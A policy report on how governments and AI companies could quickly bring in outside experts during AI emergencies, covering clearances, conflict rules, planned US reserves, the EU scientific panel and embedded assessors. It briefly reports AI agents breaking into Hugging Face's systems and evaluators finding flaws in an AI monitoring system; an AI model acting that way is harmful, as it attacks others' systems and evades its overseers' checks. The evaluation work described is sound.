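About 80% of workers going through vetting start work on a preliminary decision, before vetting is finished, according to the Performance Accountability Council, although only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter. That figure includes many people whose jobs involve no classified work, so it doesn't mean that 80% of newcomers can quickly see classified information. An agency can also grant an interim clearance after a first check. An expert told the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that the Defense Department had recently cut the wait for interim clearances to days or weeks. Other agencies use them less, or restrict holders so much that they can do little useful work.

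The agency could also look for work that needs no clearance. The suspect model's public version, the company's records and copies of the malicious code may all be unclassified, and she could start on those while waiting. Someone with a clearance would have to connect her findings to the intelligence.

### Who cannot get a clearance at all

Researchers who are not US citizens are not eligible for a security clearance. The government can give them limited access to classified information in special cases, but a large call-up could not rely on this. In 2022, noncitizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates awarded by US universities. Planners may therefore have to exclude a large share of the best people in the field or give them unclassified work.

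Past drug use excludes other candidates. Agencies often reject applicants who used illegal drugs in the year before applying, including marijuana, which is illegal under federal law even in states that allow it. The official guidelines set no fixed period, and adjudicators are meant to consider the whole person, so one agency may accept an applicant whom another would reject. Agencies sometimes make exceptions for people they badly need, but without consistent standards. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends clearer rules and shorter drug-free periods for AI specialists. Its proposals would not help people who currently use drugs illegally, because a federal statute bars them from holding a clearance.

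A researcher who is unsure whether she would pass can't easily find out in advance, and may prefer not to apply. This is a reason to ask people early, in a quiet year, when the agency has time to find someone else if they refuse.

### Hiring her company instead

The agency could sign a contract with the researcher's employer instead of appointing her. In cases of "unusual and compelling urgency", an agency can skip open competition and public notice, and a protest from a losing company doesn't suspend the work. The agency may also be able to redirect an existing contract, if the terms allow.

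An agency can bring in outside experts faster if it signs a standing contract before the emergency. In an "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract, the government chooses several suppliers and agrees terms with them, then places orders as needed. Setting one up usually takes several months or more, but each order then takes a few weeks, or at most a month or two. For a response within days, an agency would do better to keep experts on retainer who have already signed, passed their checks and received their passes, and who bill only for the hours they work.

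Most of the personal conflict rules do not apply to contractors' staff, so the researcher's stock is less of a problem. The company then has a conflict of its own, because it could gain inside knowledge or an advantage in winning later contracts. Contractors must also leave government decisions to officials, and the agency needs enough expertise of its own to judge their advice. This is hardest for the agencies that most need a call-up. If nobody at the agency can tell whether the researcher's diagnosis is right, she will in practice be making the decision.

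Bringing experts in through a contract doesn't shorten the security clearance process, and contractors' staff sometimes have more trouble than federal employees transferring a clearance between agencies.

### Which delays an agency can remove beforehand

Most of the waiting could happen before an emergency. An agency can appoint a researcher on an intermittent basis, grant her a security clearance, and let her keep working at her company until the agency needs her.

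| Step | If the agency starts in the emergency | If it has prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Days to months | Already signed, to be used as needed |
| Conflict check | Lawyers examine all her holdings | Lawyers know her holdings and check only the new task |
| Clearance | About five to eight months | Complete |
| Pass, computer and accounts | A few weeks | Issued and tested |
| Release by her employer | Negotiated during the crisis | Agreed in writing, but the employer may still refuse |

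This preparation costs little and prevents delay. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing a dozen expert reviewers would cost somewhat more than $60,000. An agency would also need staff to recruit the reviewers and keep their files current, and many federal hiring teams are understaffed and know little about AI. Partly for this reason, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a national reserve corps with its own office.

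Preparation can't guarantee that an employer will release its expert. Under the IPA, either side may end an assignment at any time; OPM recommends 30 days' notice but doesn't require it. A university that agreed to lend a professor may need her itself during a crisis. One expert told the institute's researchers that academics sometimes struggle to get leave for such assignments even in ordinary times. If the agency appoints an expert directly, her company has no lending agreement to cancel, but she still needs leave, and the job protection that Congress gave FEMA's reservists in 2022 does not cover her.

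Lawyers can't resolve every conflict of interest ahead of time, because nobody knows whose model will be involved in an incident. An agency can reduce the risk that conflicts will exclude all its experts by choosing people with different employers. If it has two specialists in model security who work for competing companies, an incident at one company will exclude one of them from the start, and the lawyers can concentrate on whether the other may take part. A professor with no company stock would be a useful third specialist.

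### The case for keeping the rules

These delays have a purpose. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) justifies vetting on the grounds that staff misconduct can damage national security and public trust. In an AI emergency, outsiders might see intelligence sources, unpatched software flaws or a competitor's model. Spies would want to get someone onto the team, and a rushed check is more likely to miss that person.

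The conflict rules address a different danger, which is that an official with stock in an AI company might, perhaps without noticing, play down a flaw in its model or exaggerate one in a rival's. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) quotes critics of the arrangement that the Justice Department approved. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" at the time. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, asked which employer such a person would be more loyal to. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington thought people who wanted to serve should leave their companies first.

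Supporters of looser rules reply that strict rules also do harm. When President Kennedy proposed the laws in 1961, he warned that they could create "wholly unnecessary obstacles" to recruiting qualified people, and he specifically wanted part-time experts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy adds that a call-up lasts only days or weeks and involves mostly technical tasks, which leaves less room for abuse than a long policy job.

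A short term of service is a good reason to let someone with company stock trace how malicious code spreads, but a poor reason to let her advise on which company to restrict. A single decision in her first week, such as whether to take a model offline, could be worth billions of dollars to one company. An agency could relax the rules on pay and paperwork while leaving section 208, the conflict-of-interest law, as it is. If the agency needs the knowledge of someone it can't appoint, it can still question her as an employee of her company, which makes clear that she represents its interests.

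### How the UK compares

British rules, unlike the IPA, allow for-profit companies to lend staff to government. A company can second an employee to a government department, keeping her on its payroll while the department directs her work and usually reimburses some or all of her salary. The AI Security Institute has drawn on outsiders since it began as a taskforce in 2023. Its first research director, Yarin Gal, remained a professor at Oxford while in the role.

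The UK has a basic employment check and three main levels of national security vetting above it. The Counter-Terrorist Check is for people who work close to sensitive sites or material. Security Check clearance gives regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting gives regular access to top secret material. The vetting agency has traditionally aimed to finish most Security Checks within 25 working days and most Developed Vetting cases within 95. It missed these targets badly during a backlog after the pandemic. Even when the agency meets its targets, a secondee who needs access to top secret material can wait more than four months.

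Foreign nationals have a better chance of joining government in the UK than in the US, which matters in a field as international as AI. Some UK posts are open only to British citizens, but citizenship is not a general requirement. However, vetting officers normally expect five years' residence in the UK for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, so someone who moved there last year would not normally qualify for either.

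British departments also have more discretion than US agencies over conflicts of interest. Secondees must declare their interests, and managers decide what they may work on, whereas in the US a criminal law on financial interests sets the limits. The British approach is quicker but relies more on managers' judgment. For example, if an AI company seconded an employee to the AI Security Institute, her managers there would have to keep her from testing her employer's models or a direct competitor's.

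## Which governments have set up AI reserves, and how far have they got?

The United States ordered work on an AI reserve in June 2026, but six months later it had apparently not opened recruitment. Two earlier plans for civilian technology reserves stalled in Congress. The US Tech Force has hired about 500 engineers, but as full-time staff. The European Union has a panel of independent AI experts who can warn regulators about a dangerous model, but it advises rather than supplying extra staff.

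### The order of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 5(b) gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Its members would be AI experts from outside government who help with national security problems as needed. OPM has to coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security and consult defence, energy and intelligence officials.

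OPM could meet this deadline without signing up a single reservist, because it was only ordered to begin. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes the clause sound stronger by listing "establishing" the reserve among the memorandum's measures. The memorandum sets no size, pay or trigger for the reserve. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law-firm alert reprinted by Mondaq, points out that the memorandum also does not explain how the reserve will be created.

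The published text is also vague about what the reservists would do. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from failures of AI systems, including attacks on them, but none of the public instructions use the term. The classified annex, which was due within 90 days, may use it. The public text fits an emergency team and a pool of occasional advisers equally well.

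Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on AI policy, warned in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* that the reserve has no money of its own and no basis in statute, so it might not survive a change of administration. The group wants Congress to write a reserve of experts with security clearances into the annual defence bill. The idea also had support on the political right before the memorandum. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) asked Congress in March for a part-time "Tech Force Reserve", arguing that pay caps, slow hiring and rules on selling shares keep AI experts out of government.

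### A website published by mistake

On 1 December OPM briefly posted a draft recruitment page at scout.gov. The page invited technology workers to join an on-call AI reserve, in which they would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, according to *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Washington Sun. An OPM spokesperson said that staff had published the page in error and that the draft reflected the president's order.

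The page is the best public evidence of OPM's plans, but it was a draft, and outsiders know it only from screenshots. According to the draft, members would probably become special government employees. OPM was still working on the conflict-of-interest rules with federal ethics officials two months after the deadline to begin. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, warned that unpaid posts also carry strict rules, and told The Washington Sun that this had been tried before and had been difficult.

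Applicants would have to be US citizens with security clearances. If they must already hold a clearance, the reserve could start quickly, because OPM would avoid months of vetting. But it would draw mainly on defence contractors and former officials, and miss most academics and many researchers at AI companies. If applicants only need to be willing to go through vetting, the pool is much larger, but the first members would not be ready until well into 2027.

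The focus on the Defense Department is odd because OPM has to build the reserve with Homeland Security, which is mainly responsible for protecting civilian agencies from cyberattacks. The day before the page appeared, federal cyber officials had reported automated AI attacks on government networks. Unless the final version covers other departments, the reserve might have nobody to send when civilian agencies are attacked this way, which is one of the more likely emergencies.

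### Reserves that stayed on paper

In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on AI strategy, recommended a civilian National Reserve Digital Corps of technologists who would work for the government part-time. The commissioners then pressed for action, after hundreds of officials had told them that the government lacked digital talent (The Well News, *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*).

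Representatives Tony Gonzales and Robin Kelly turned the proposal into a bill for a National Digital Reserve Corps. Reservists would have signed up for three years and worked for the government about 30 days a year. The bill did not become law in 2021–22, and neither did a second version introduced in 2023.

The civilian cybersecurity reserve was closer to an emergency force. In 2021, Senators Jacky Rosen and Marsha Blackburn proposed a pilot that would have let the government temporarily hire former military and civilian cyber specialists after a serious attack. They would have needed less training than most outsiders because they had done similar work in government. The bill did not become law on its own either.

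Both plans needed Congress to act, and neither got far enough to provide evidence about turnout or readiness. OPM's reserve relies on powers the executive branch already has, which means that it doesn't need Congress to act but also that a later president could cancel it.

### Four executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army took a faster route by making four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new Army Reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI and was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Each was to serve about 120 hours a year and keep his company job.

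The Army didn't need a new law, because it can commission civilians with special skills directly, as it does with doctors. Members of the Army Reserve already have a pay scale, a chain of command and a legal right to return to their jobs, all of which a civilian reserve has to create or do without.

However, Detachment 201 adds almost no surge capacity. Its four members each work 120 hours a year, a total of 480 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time job. The Army wanted senior advice on adopting technology, and the unit is better suited to that than to examining a failed AI system at short notice. It does show that the government can bring in people from leading AI companies when it gives them a recognized status and asks for only three weeks a year.

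### What Tech Force shows about speed

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 people a year, mostly early in their careers. It is not a reserve. Members are full-time federal employees, and those from partner companies have to resign or take unpaid leave, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. *US government launches 'Tech Force' to hire AI talent* (Duffy, 2025) puts expected salaries at roughly $130,000 to $195,000. In July 2026 OPM added a branch called War Force to fill hundreds of engineering jobs at the Defense Department, according to *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (Jamison, 2026).

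Tech Force is still useful evidence, because the same office is running both programs and had strong political support for Tech Force. The program easily attracted interest but was slow to get people to work. More than 35,000 people had come forward by January, according to FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios touts ‘incredible’ interest in Tech Force*. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* reports that by May OPM had hired about 200 people, of whom 10 had started. The number at work reached about 60 in June and about 500, half the original goal, nearly a year after the launch.

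An official at the Department of Energy blamed lengthy onboarding at the agencies. Another official said the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring harder. A reserve could avoid some of these problems, since its members would not have to move or leave their jobs. But members who still work for an AI company would need closer checks for conflicts of interest, a problem Tech Force mostly avoids.

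Many reservists could also end up waiting on a list, as the former nurses in England did, if OPM recruits them and another department has to pay for them. OPM had a similar problem with the former Presidential Management Fellows program, for which it selected finalists and left the hiring to agencies. Over the program's last ten years, about half of the finalists never got a federal job. LawAI thinks this was partly because agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and partly because slow hiring drove finalists to look elsewhere.

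### The draft and the fuller proposal

In outline, OPM's draft resembles the National AI Reserve Corps that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed in November 2025. Both rely on people who keep their ordinary jobs, and both would make them special government employees. The proposal goes much further on what makes reservists able and willing to come:

| | Proposed reserve corps | OPM's reserve, as reported in December 2026 |
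|---|---|---|
| Clearance | The government sponsors it before any emergency | A requirement for applicants |
| Pay | Federal rates or a special stipend during a call-up, with employers making up the difference where legal | Apparently none |
| Job protection | Similar to that of military reservists | None reported |
| Joint exercises | Perhaps twice a year, with the agencies that would use the reservists | None reported |
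| Conflicts of interest | Relaxed rules, plus barriers to some information and decisions | No advice on matters tied to the member's employer, with detailed rules unfinished |

OPM may add some of these features later. It could organize exercises under its existing powers if it found the money. The institute suggested holding them alongside major AI conferences, which many reservists would attend anyway. Former officials had told the institute that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion over who is in charge, because their members come from different institutions and have rarely worked together.

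Job protection and special pay are harder because they need Congress to act. The lack of federal pay may hardly matter to a researcher whose AI company keeps paying her salary, but it could keep an independent researcher from joining. An unpaid reserve would therefore tend to fill up with company employees, who have the most serious conflicts of interest.

Several researchers at leading AI companies told the institute that they would be less likely to join a program run by Homeland Security, citing its bureaucracy and their objections to its work. Putting OPM in charge partly avoids this problem, and OPM knows the hiring rules. But it does not handle emergencies, so another department will have to direct the reservists once they arrive.

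### Whose interests would reservists serve?

Critics worry that such a reserve would give AI companies influence over the government that is supposed to check them. The institute supports a reserve, but it described why a company might want its staff in one. The staff would come back with contacts and knowledge of how officials make decisions. If the company's own model had caused the emergency, helping with the response could limit the damage to its reputation and perhaps reduce its liability.

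Officials say that members would never advise on matters tied to their employers. That rule works for a narrow task, such as tracing an attack that used a rival's model, but much less well for the main task on OPM's page, which was to explain "where advanced models are reliable, where they fail". Only a handful of companies make the most advanced models, and nearly any answer affects what the government buys or restricts, so a member could steer officials toward her employer's products without mentioning the company.

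The problem would be more serious if the government used reservists to check companies' safety claims. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, is also vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of federal officials that Trump announced in October. Its members are considering how the government could verify such claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Staff borrowed from the same few companies would be poor judges of those claims, even if each avoided her own employer's models.

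Supporters answer that the government has little choice, because the companies that build AI have the most current knowledge of it. The institute argued that keeping hundreds of specialists on the federal payroll at competitive salaries would cost far too much and would probably break existing pay limits. Their knowledge would also go out of date, whereas a reservist stays current through her ordinary job at no cost to the government. This is a good argument for consulting company staff, but it does not show that they should make up most of a reserve. Universities and nonprofit evaluators also have people who work with the latest models, though fewer than the companies do.

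Both sides have reason to want more permanent experts. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called outside advisers a "band aid" and said the government needs skilled staff of its own. Those staff would have to judge reservists' advice and notice when it suited the reservists' employers. Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026) reports a net loss of about 16,700 federal technology workers under the Trump administration by June. The 500 engineers in Tech Force equal about 3% of that loss.

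### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, provides for a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of any company that supplies AI systems or models. That requirement excludes most of the people OPM hopes to recruit. The European Commission selects the members, and its rules allow up to 60, mostly from Europe, for renewable two-year terms.

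The panel has one power that no American reserve has had. Under Article 90 of the act, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced models, if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand documents from the company or test the model. The Commission can also appoint panel members to help with the testing, which is the closest the law comes to calling up a reserve. If the risk proves serious, the Commission can restrict the model or have the company withdraw it from the market.

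An alert does not require the Commission to act. The panel may also have little evidence to base one on, because its members are outsiders who can ask the Commission to request information from a company but have no right to inspect its systems. The article on alerts has applied only since 2 August 2026. Alerts would probably work best for a danger that builds up over weeks, because the panel must first write out its reasons and the Commission must inform a board of national representatives before using its powers.

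## How can outside experts get into AI companies quickly?

The EU's panel can warn about a dangerous model, but the company that built it holds most of the evidence, and outsiders usually see it only if the company agrees. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. Anthropic had a team at work within about five weeks, and OpenAI signed agreements after about nine. Both companies' arrangements included METR, which had tested their models for years. An evaluator who hadn't worked with the company before would probably wait longer, mostly because the contract would take longer to agree.

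### What an outsider needs

An outside expert needs a contract, a background check, a company laptop with accounts, access to the relevant models and records, and someone on the staff who can explain the systems. Evaluators have reported how long their visits lasted but rarely how long each of these steps took. The times below are rough estimates for someone the company has never worked with:

| Step | Likely time | Usual cause of delay |
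|---|---|---|
| Contract | Three to nine weeks | Disagreement over what she may publish |
| Background check | A few days to three weeks | Past jobs or homes abroad |
| Laptop, pass and accounts | One to five days | Security approval for each system |
| Models and records | Days for the first files, weeks for a full set | Nobody knows exactly what she needs until she starts |
| A guide | None, if the company frees someone | The best guides are busy with the emergency |

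The fastest recorded case followed an emergency. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, sent three people to investigate, and they had published their findings by the end of August. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. A few more trained readers would have helped, because the three had too much to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them as admitting that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with significantly worse judgment than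 human researchers.

METR and Redwood also sent one researcher each to work inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. A METR staff member spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic. Three weeks is evidently long enough for an experienced evaluator to learn the systems and finish a narrow piece of work. But if every visitor needs their own escort, a company hosting twenty of them could have to take that many employees off other work.

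### The access that exists

Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes furthest. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto their findings. METR may dispute the redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

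METR's access is the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing. At the lowest level, evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level. It is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access. A group of reservists whom Anthropic had never met would presumably start at the lowest level too, which is a strong reason for them to seek access before an emergency.

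OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November. The assessors publish independently under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but the company may redact confidential information and request delays.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Agreed work | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, examining whether models try to undermine safeguards | OpenAI selects the staff they may talk to |
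| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second, broader assessment still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish |

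OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but critics said the access given was much less than that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

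In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of partners, but noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. An assessor can do a narrow task well, but in an emergency she may need to follow the evidence into systems that her contract doesn't cover.

### Who controls what she may publish

Confidentiality agreements are normal for outside contractors, and a short one could be signed in a day. Negotiations slow down when the outsider also wants to publish. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over embedded assessors' reports, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its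 discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over full reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

The terms can affect what outsiders publish even when a company never suppresses a conclusion. After the three-week visit, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. METR and Redwood said that OpenAI's feedback on their Hugging Face report changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and that they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that they made some decisions partly because they feared deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

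An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement lets the team publish what an employee says in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could slow publication of an urgent warning that rests on one employee's account.

In a reserve, publication rights matter most for well-known sceptics whose public verdict could persuade others. They are of little use if the company can suppress that verdict. A programmer who helps trace a fault could accept much stricter terms and start sooner.

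### Trade secrets, rivals and her present employer

US trade-secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that showed its training methods to fifty visitors without written terms could weaken its legal protection and risk a leak. The law gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. This immunity doesn't help an assessor who has found something dangerous but legal.

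Companies also fear that assessors will carry secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, they have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring assessors from working at two companies at the same time. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods. These may be hard to enforce against individuals, because California, where OpenAI is based, largely voids agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A company can still refuse to admit anyone who won't accept its terms.

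Limiting each expert to one company would shrink an already small reserve. Twelve reviewers split among four companies would leave three for each, or fewer if anyone declined. The rule would also prevent reviewers from comparing companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all within one month. According to the report, METR had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. An exception for people who assess risks and don't build competing models would preserve this kind of work.

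An expert's current employer may also object. Many employment contracts require permission for outside work and give the employer rights over inventions. If a university researcher designs a monitoring tool while working at an AI company, the university and the company might both claim it. Researchers from rival AI companies are harder to bring in, because their contracts may forbid them to help a competitor and discussing training plans could raise antitrust questions. University and nonprofit staff are therefore the easiest to admit, provided their employers have agreed in writing to release them and to give up claims on the emergency work.

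### Foreign nationals and export rules

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in a San Francisco office. The rules exempt permanent residents and don't cover published information. Letting an expert read material remotely from abroad can be an ordinary export.

Only some AI documents are export-controlled, and whether a company needs a licence to show them to a foreign reviewer depends on the technology and the reviewer's country. The company may need no licence to show a British reviewer material that would require one for a Chinese citizen. Lawyers first have to classify what the reviewer will see, which is difficult if the investigation has no fixed scope. If the company does need a licence, the government is supposed to decide or refer the case upward within 90 days, not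 counting certain pauses, and that is far too slow for an emergency.

These rules are less of an obstacle than the ban on security clearances for noncitizens, because a company can often give a foreign reviewer useful work that involves no controlled technology. For example, it might show her test results and incident records and leave the code to colleagues, though someone has to sort the files beforehand.

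### Companies on the stock market

Stock market rules will apply to more of these visits. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported in November that Anthropic planned to go public later that month. An outside expert might learn that the company's next model has failed an important safety test. If investors would want to know this, insider-trading law forbids her to trade on it or pass it to someone who might. Courts can treat consultants as temporary insiders, so she isn't exempt just because another organization employs her.

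Another rule, Regulation FD, restricts listed companies from giving important news to selected investors or market professionals before the public, with an exception for people who have agreed to keep it confidential. Signing such an agreement and promising not to trade should take her a day at most. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic goes further and expects evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This could exclude many former employees.

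Publication takes more care, since an unfavorable report could move the share price. A company preparing to list must be careful about its public statements, and investors can sue if its prospectus leaves out an important fact. Even so, METR published its November report on Anthropic's research speed during the month of the planned listing. The parties can agree on who sees the report first and when it will be published.

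A confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the US market regulator, the SEC. Like the protection for disclosing trade secrets, this rule covers only reports of possible lawbreaking.

### Who pays if something goes wrong

An outside expert might delete records, expose customer data or let someone steal a model. The loss could run to billions of dollars, and no professor or small nonprofit could accept unlimited liability for it. The company could also sue her if her verdict is too harsh, as could people harmed by the model if it is too lenient. A contract can cap her liability for honest mistakes and have the company or an insurer cover her legal costs. Oxford gave similar protection to the RECOVERY trial's monitoring committee.

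An outside expert's agreement with the company should also describe what she may do on its systems. US computer-crime law forbids access without authorization, and testing a safeguard can look much like attacking it. General permission to "assess safety" may leave her unsure whether a particular test is legal. Naming an employee who can approve new tests within hours would remove most of that doubt.

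### Why companies limit access, and why evaluators want more

Companies have good reasons to be cautious about letting outsiders in. A stolen model could help criminals or a hostile state, and every new account gives attackers another way in. Details about training could also help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted METR's report because the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and publishing them could give others a road map for going faster. The second concern would apply even to a company with no interest in profit. Visitors also take up the time of the few employees who understand a new system.

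But an assessor may need the information a company most wants to hide. A training method can be both a trade secret and the reason a model misbehaves. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model runs. METR would ideally like the same access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions has.

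Another reason to want more access is to interview employees. Von Arx said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Employees will do this only if they feel safe. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration, and Mowshowitz thought this might discourage others from talking. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, a list of approved contacts makes frank conversations less likely.

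The companies' concerns justify keeping model weights and designs away from most visitors. They are a weaker reason for letting companies choose whom assessors may interview, because an interview can take place on site, under a confidentiality agreement, without the interviewer copying anything.

### Could six people become sixty?

The present teams are too small to provide surge capacity. Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each METR assessor. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that six people can't audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell sells security services himself, but the Hugging Face investigators had trouble with their reading, which supports his view.

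The assessors could be more useful as guides, because they already have accounts, know the systems and have met the staff. If each led four or five newcomers, six assessors could direct 24 to 30 people, who would need much less help from the company's engineers than they would without guides. The assessors would do little of their own work in the meantime, and the company would still have to admit everyone they brought. This could be slow at OpenAI, which, according to Mother Jones, often approves the members of assessment teams one by one.

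Most of the outside experts might not need to work on site. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release, as its *strengthening safety with external testing* describes. In an emergency, a few embedded assessors could study code and internal records while a larger group tested the model remotely or read transcripts that the company had cleared. Fewer people would then see the most valuable secrets, but this would work badly if the transcripts revealed those secrets.

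Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment of at least $400 million a year would be enough to employ 1,000 people at an assumed $400,000 each, although much of it will probably be spent on computing power and tools. Those people would be a large reserve if their other work could wait. But a consulting firm that expects years of business from AI companies may be reluctant to embarrass one of them, so it should not supply all the reviewers.

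### What to agree beforehand

Standing contracts would save the most time. The company and an evaluation organization would agree in advance on everything except the task, then sign a one-page order when the company needs an expert. Government evaluators already have similar agreements. By September 2025, OpenAI had worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation for more than a year under a voluntary agreement, and the two had recently added a new area of security testing (OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025)). OpenAI had a comparable agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither is an emergency contract, but they show that partners in a lasting relationship can take on new work.

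| What to prepare | What the parties should settle |
|---|---|
| Standing contract | Liability, insurance, ownership of results, and who can widen the scope |
| Vetted roster | Background checks, nationality, shareholdings and competing work, updated every six months |
| Employer's release | How long she can be away, who pays her, and a substitute if the employer refuses |
| Access package | Ready laptops, standard accounts, and files already sorted by sensitivity |
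| Publication terms | A deadline for redactions and a way to settle disputes |
| Named guides | Two employees and a deputy for each, with time set aside |

With these arrangements in place, an expert could probably start within two or three days. One roster accepted by several companies would be better than a separate list for each, because nobody knows which company will have the emergency. A university or nonprofit could run it, so that companies don't choose all their own examiners. Each company could still reject someone if it gave a security reason.

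Trial visits would show whether the preparations work. Two reservists could spend three days a year at each company, reviewing an old incident and recording how long they wait for each account and document. An old incident is less sensitive than a current one, and the company already knows what happened, so it can judge the reservists' work. Unlike the artificial tasks in a monthly exercise, the visit would also test the company's readiness.

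Safe-harbor terms would protect an expert who acts in good faith and follows the agreed security rules. The company would promise not to sue her, withdraw her organization's access or complain to her employer over an unfavourable finding. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter in September that asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A promise not to sue is easy to enforce, but retaliation is harder to prove because a company can invite someone else next time.

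These terms could also limit delays over publication. The company might have three working days to propose redactions to an urgent report, and a lawyer acceptable to both sides would have two more to decide any dispute. If there is an immediate danger to the public, the expert should be free to tell a named government office at once. That office would need staff who can receive secret technical evidence at night or on a weekend.

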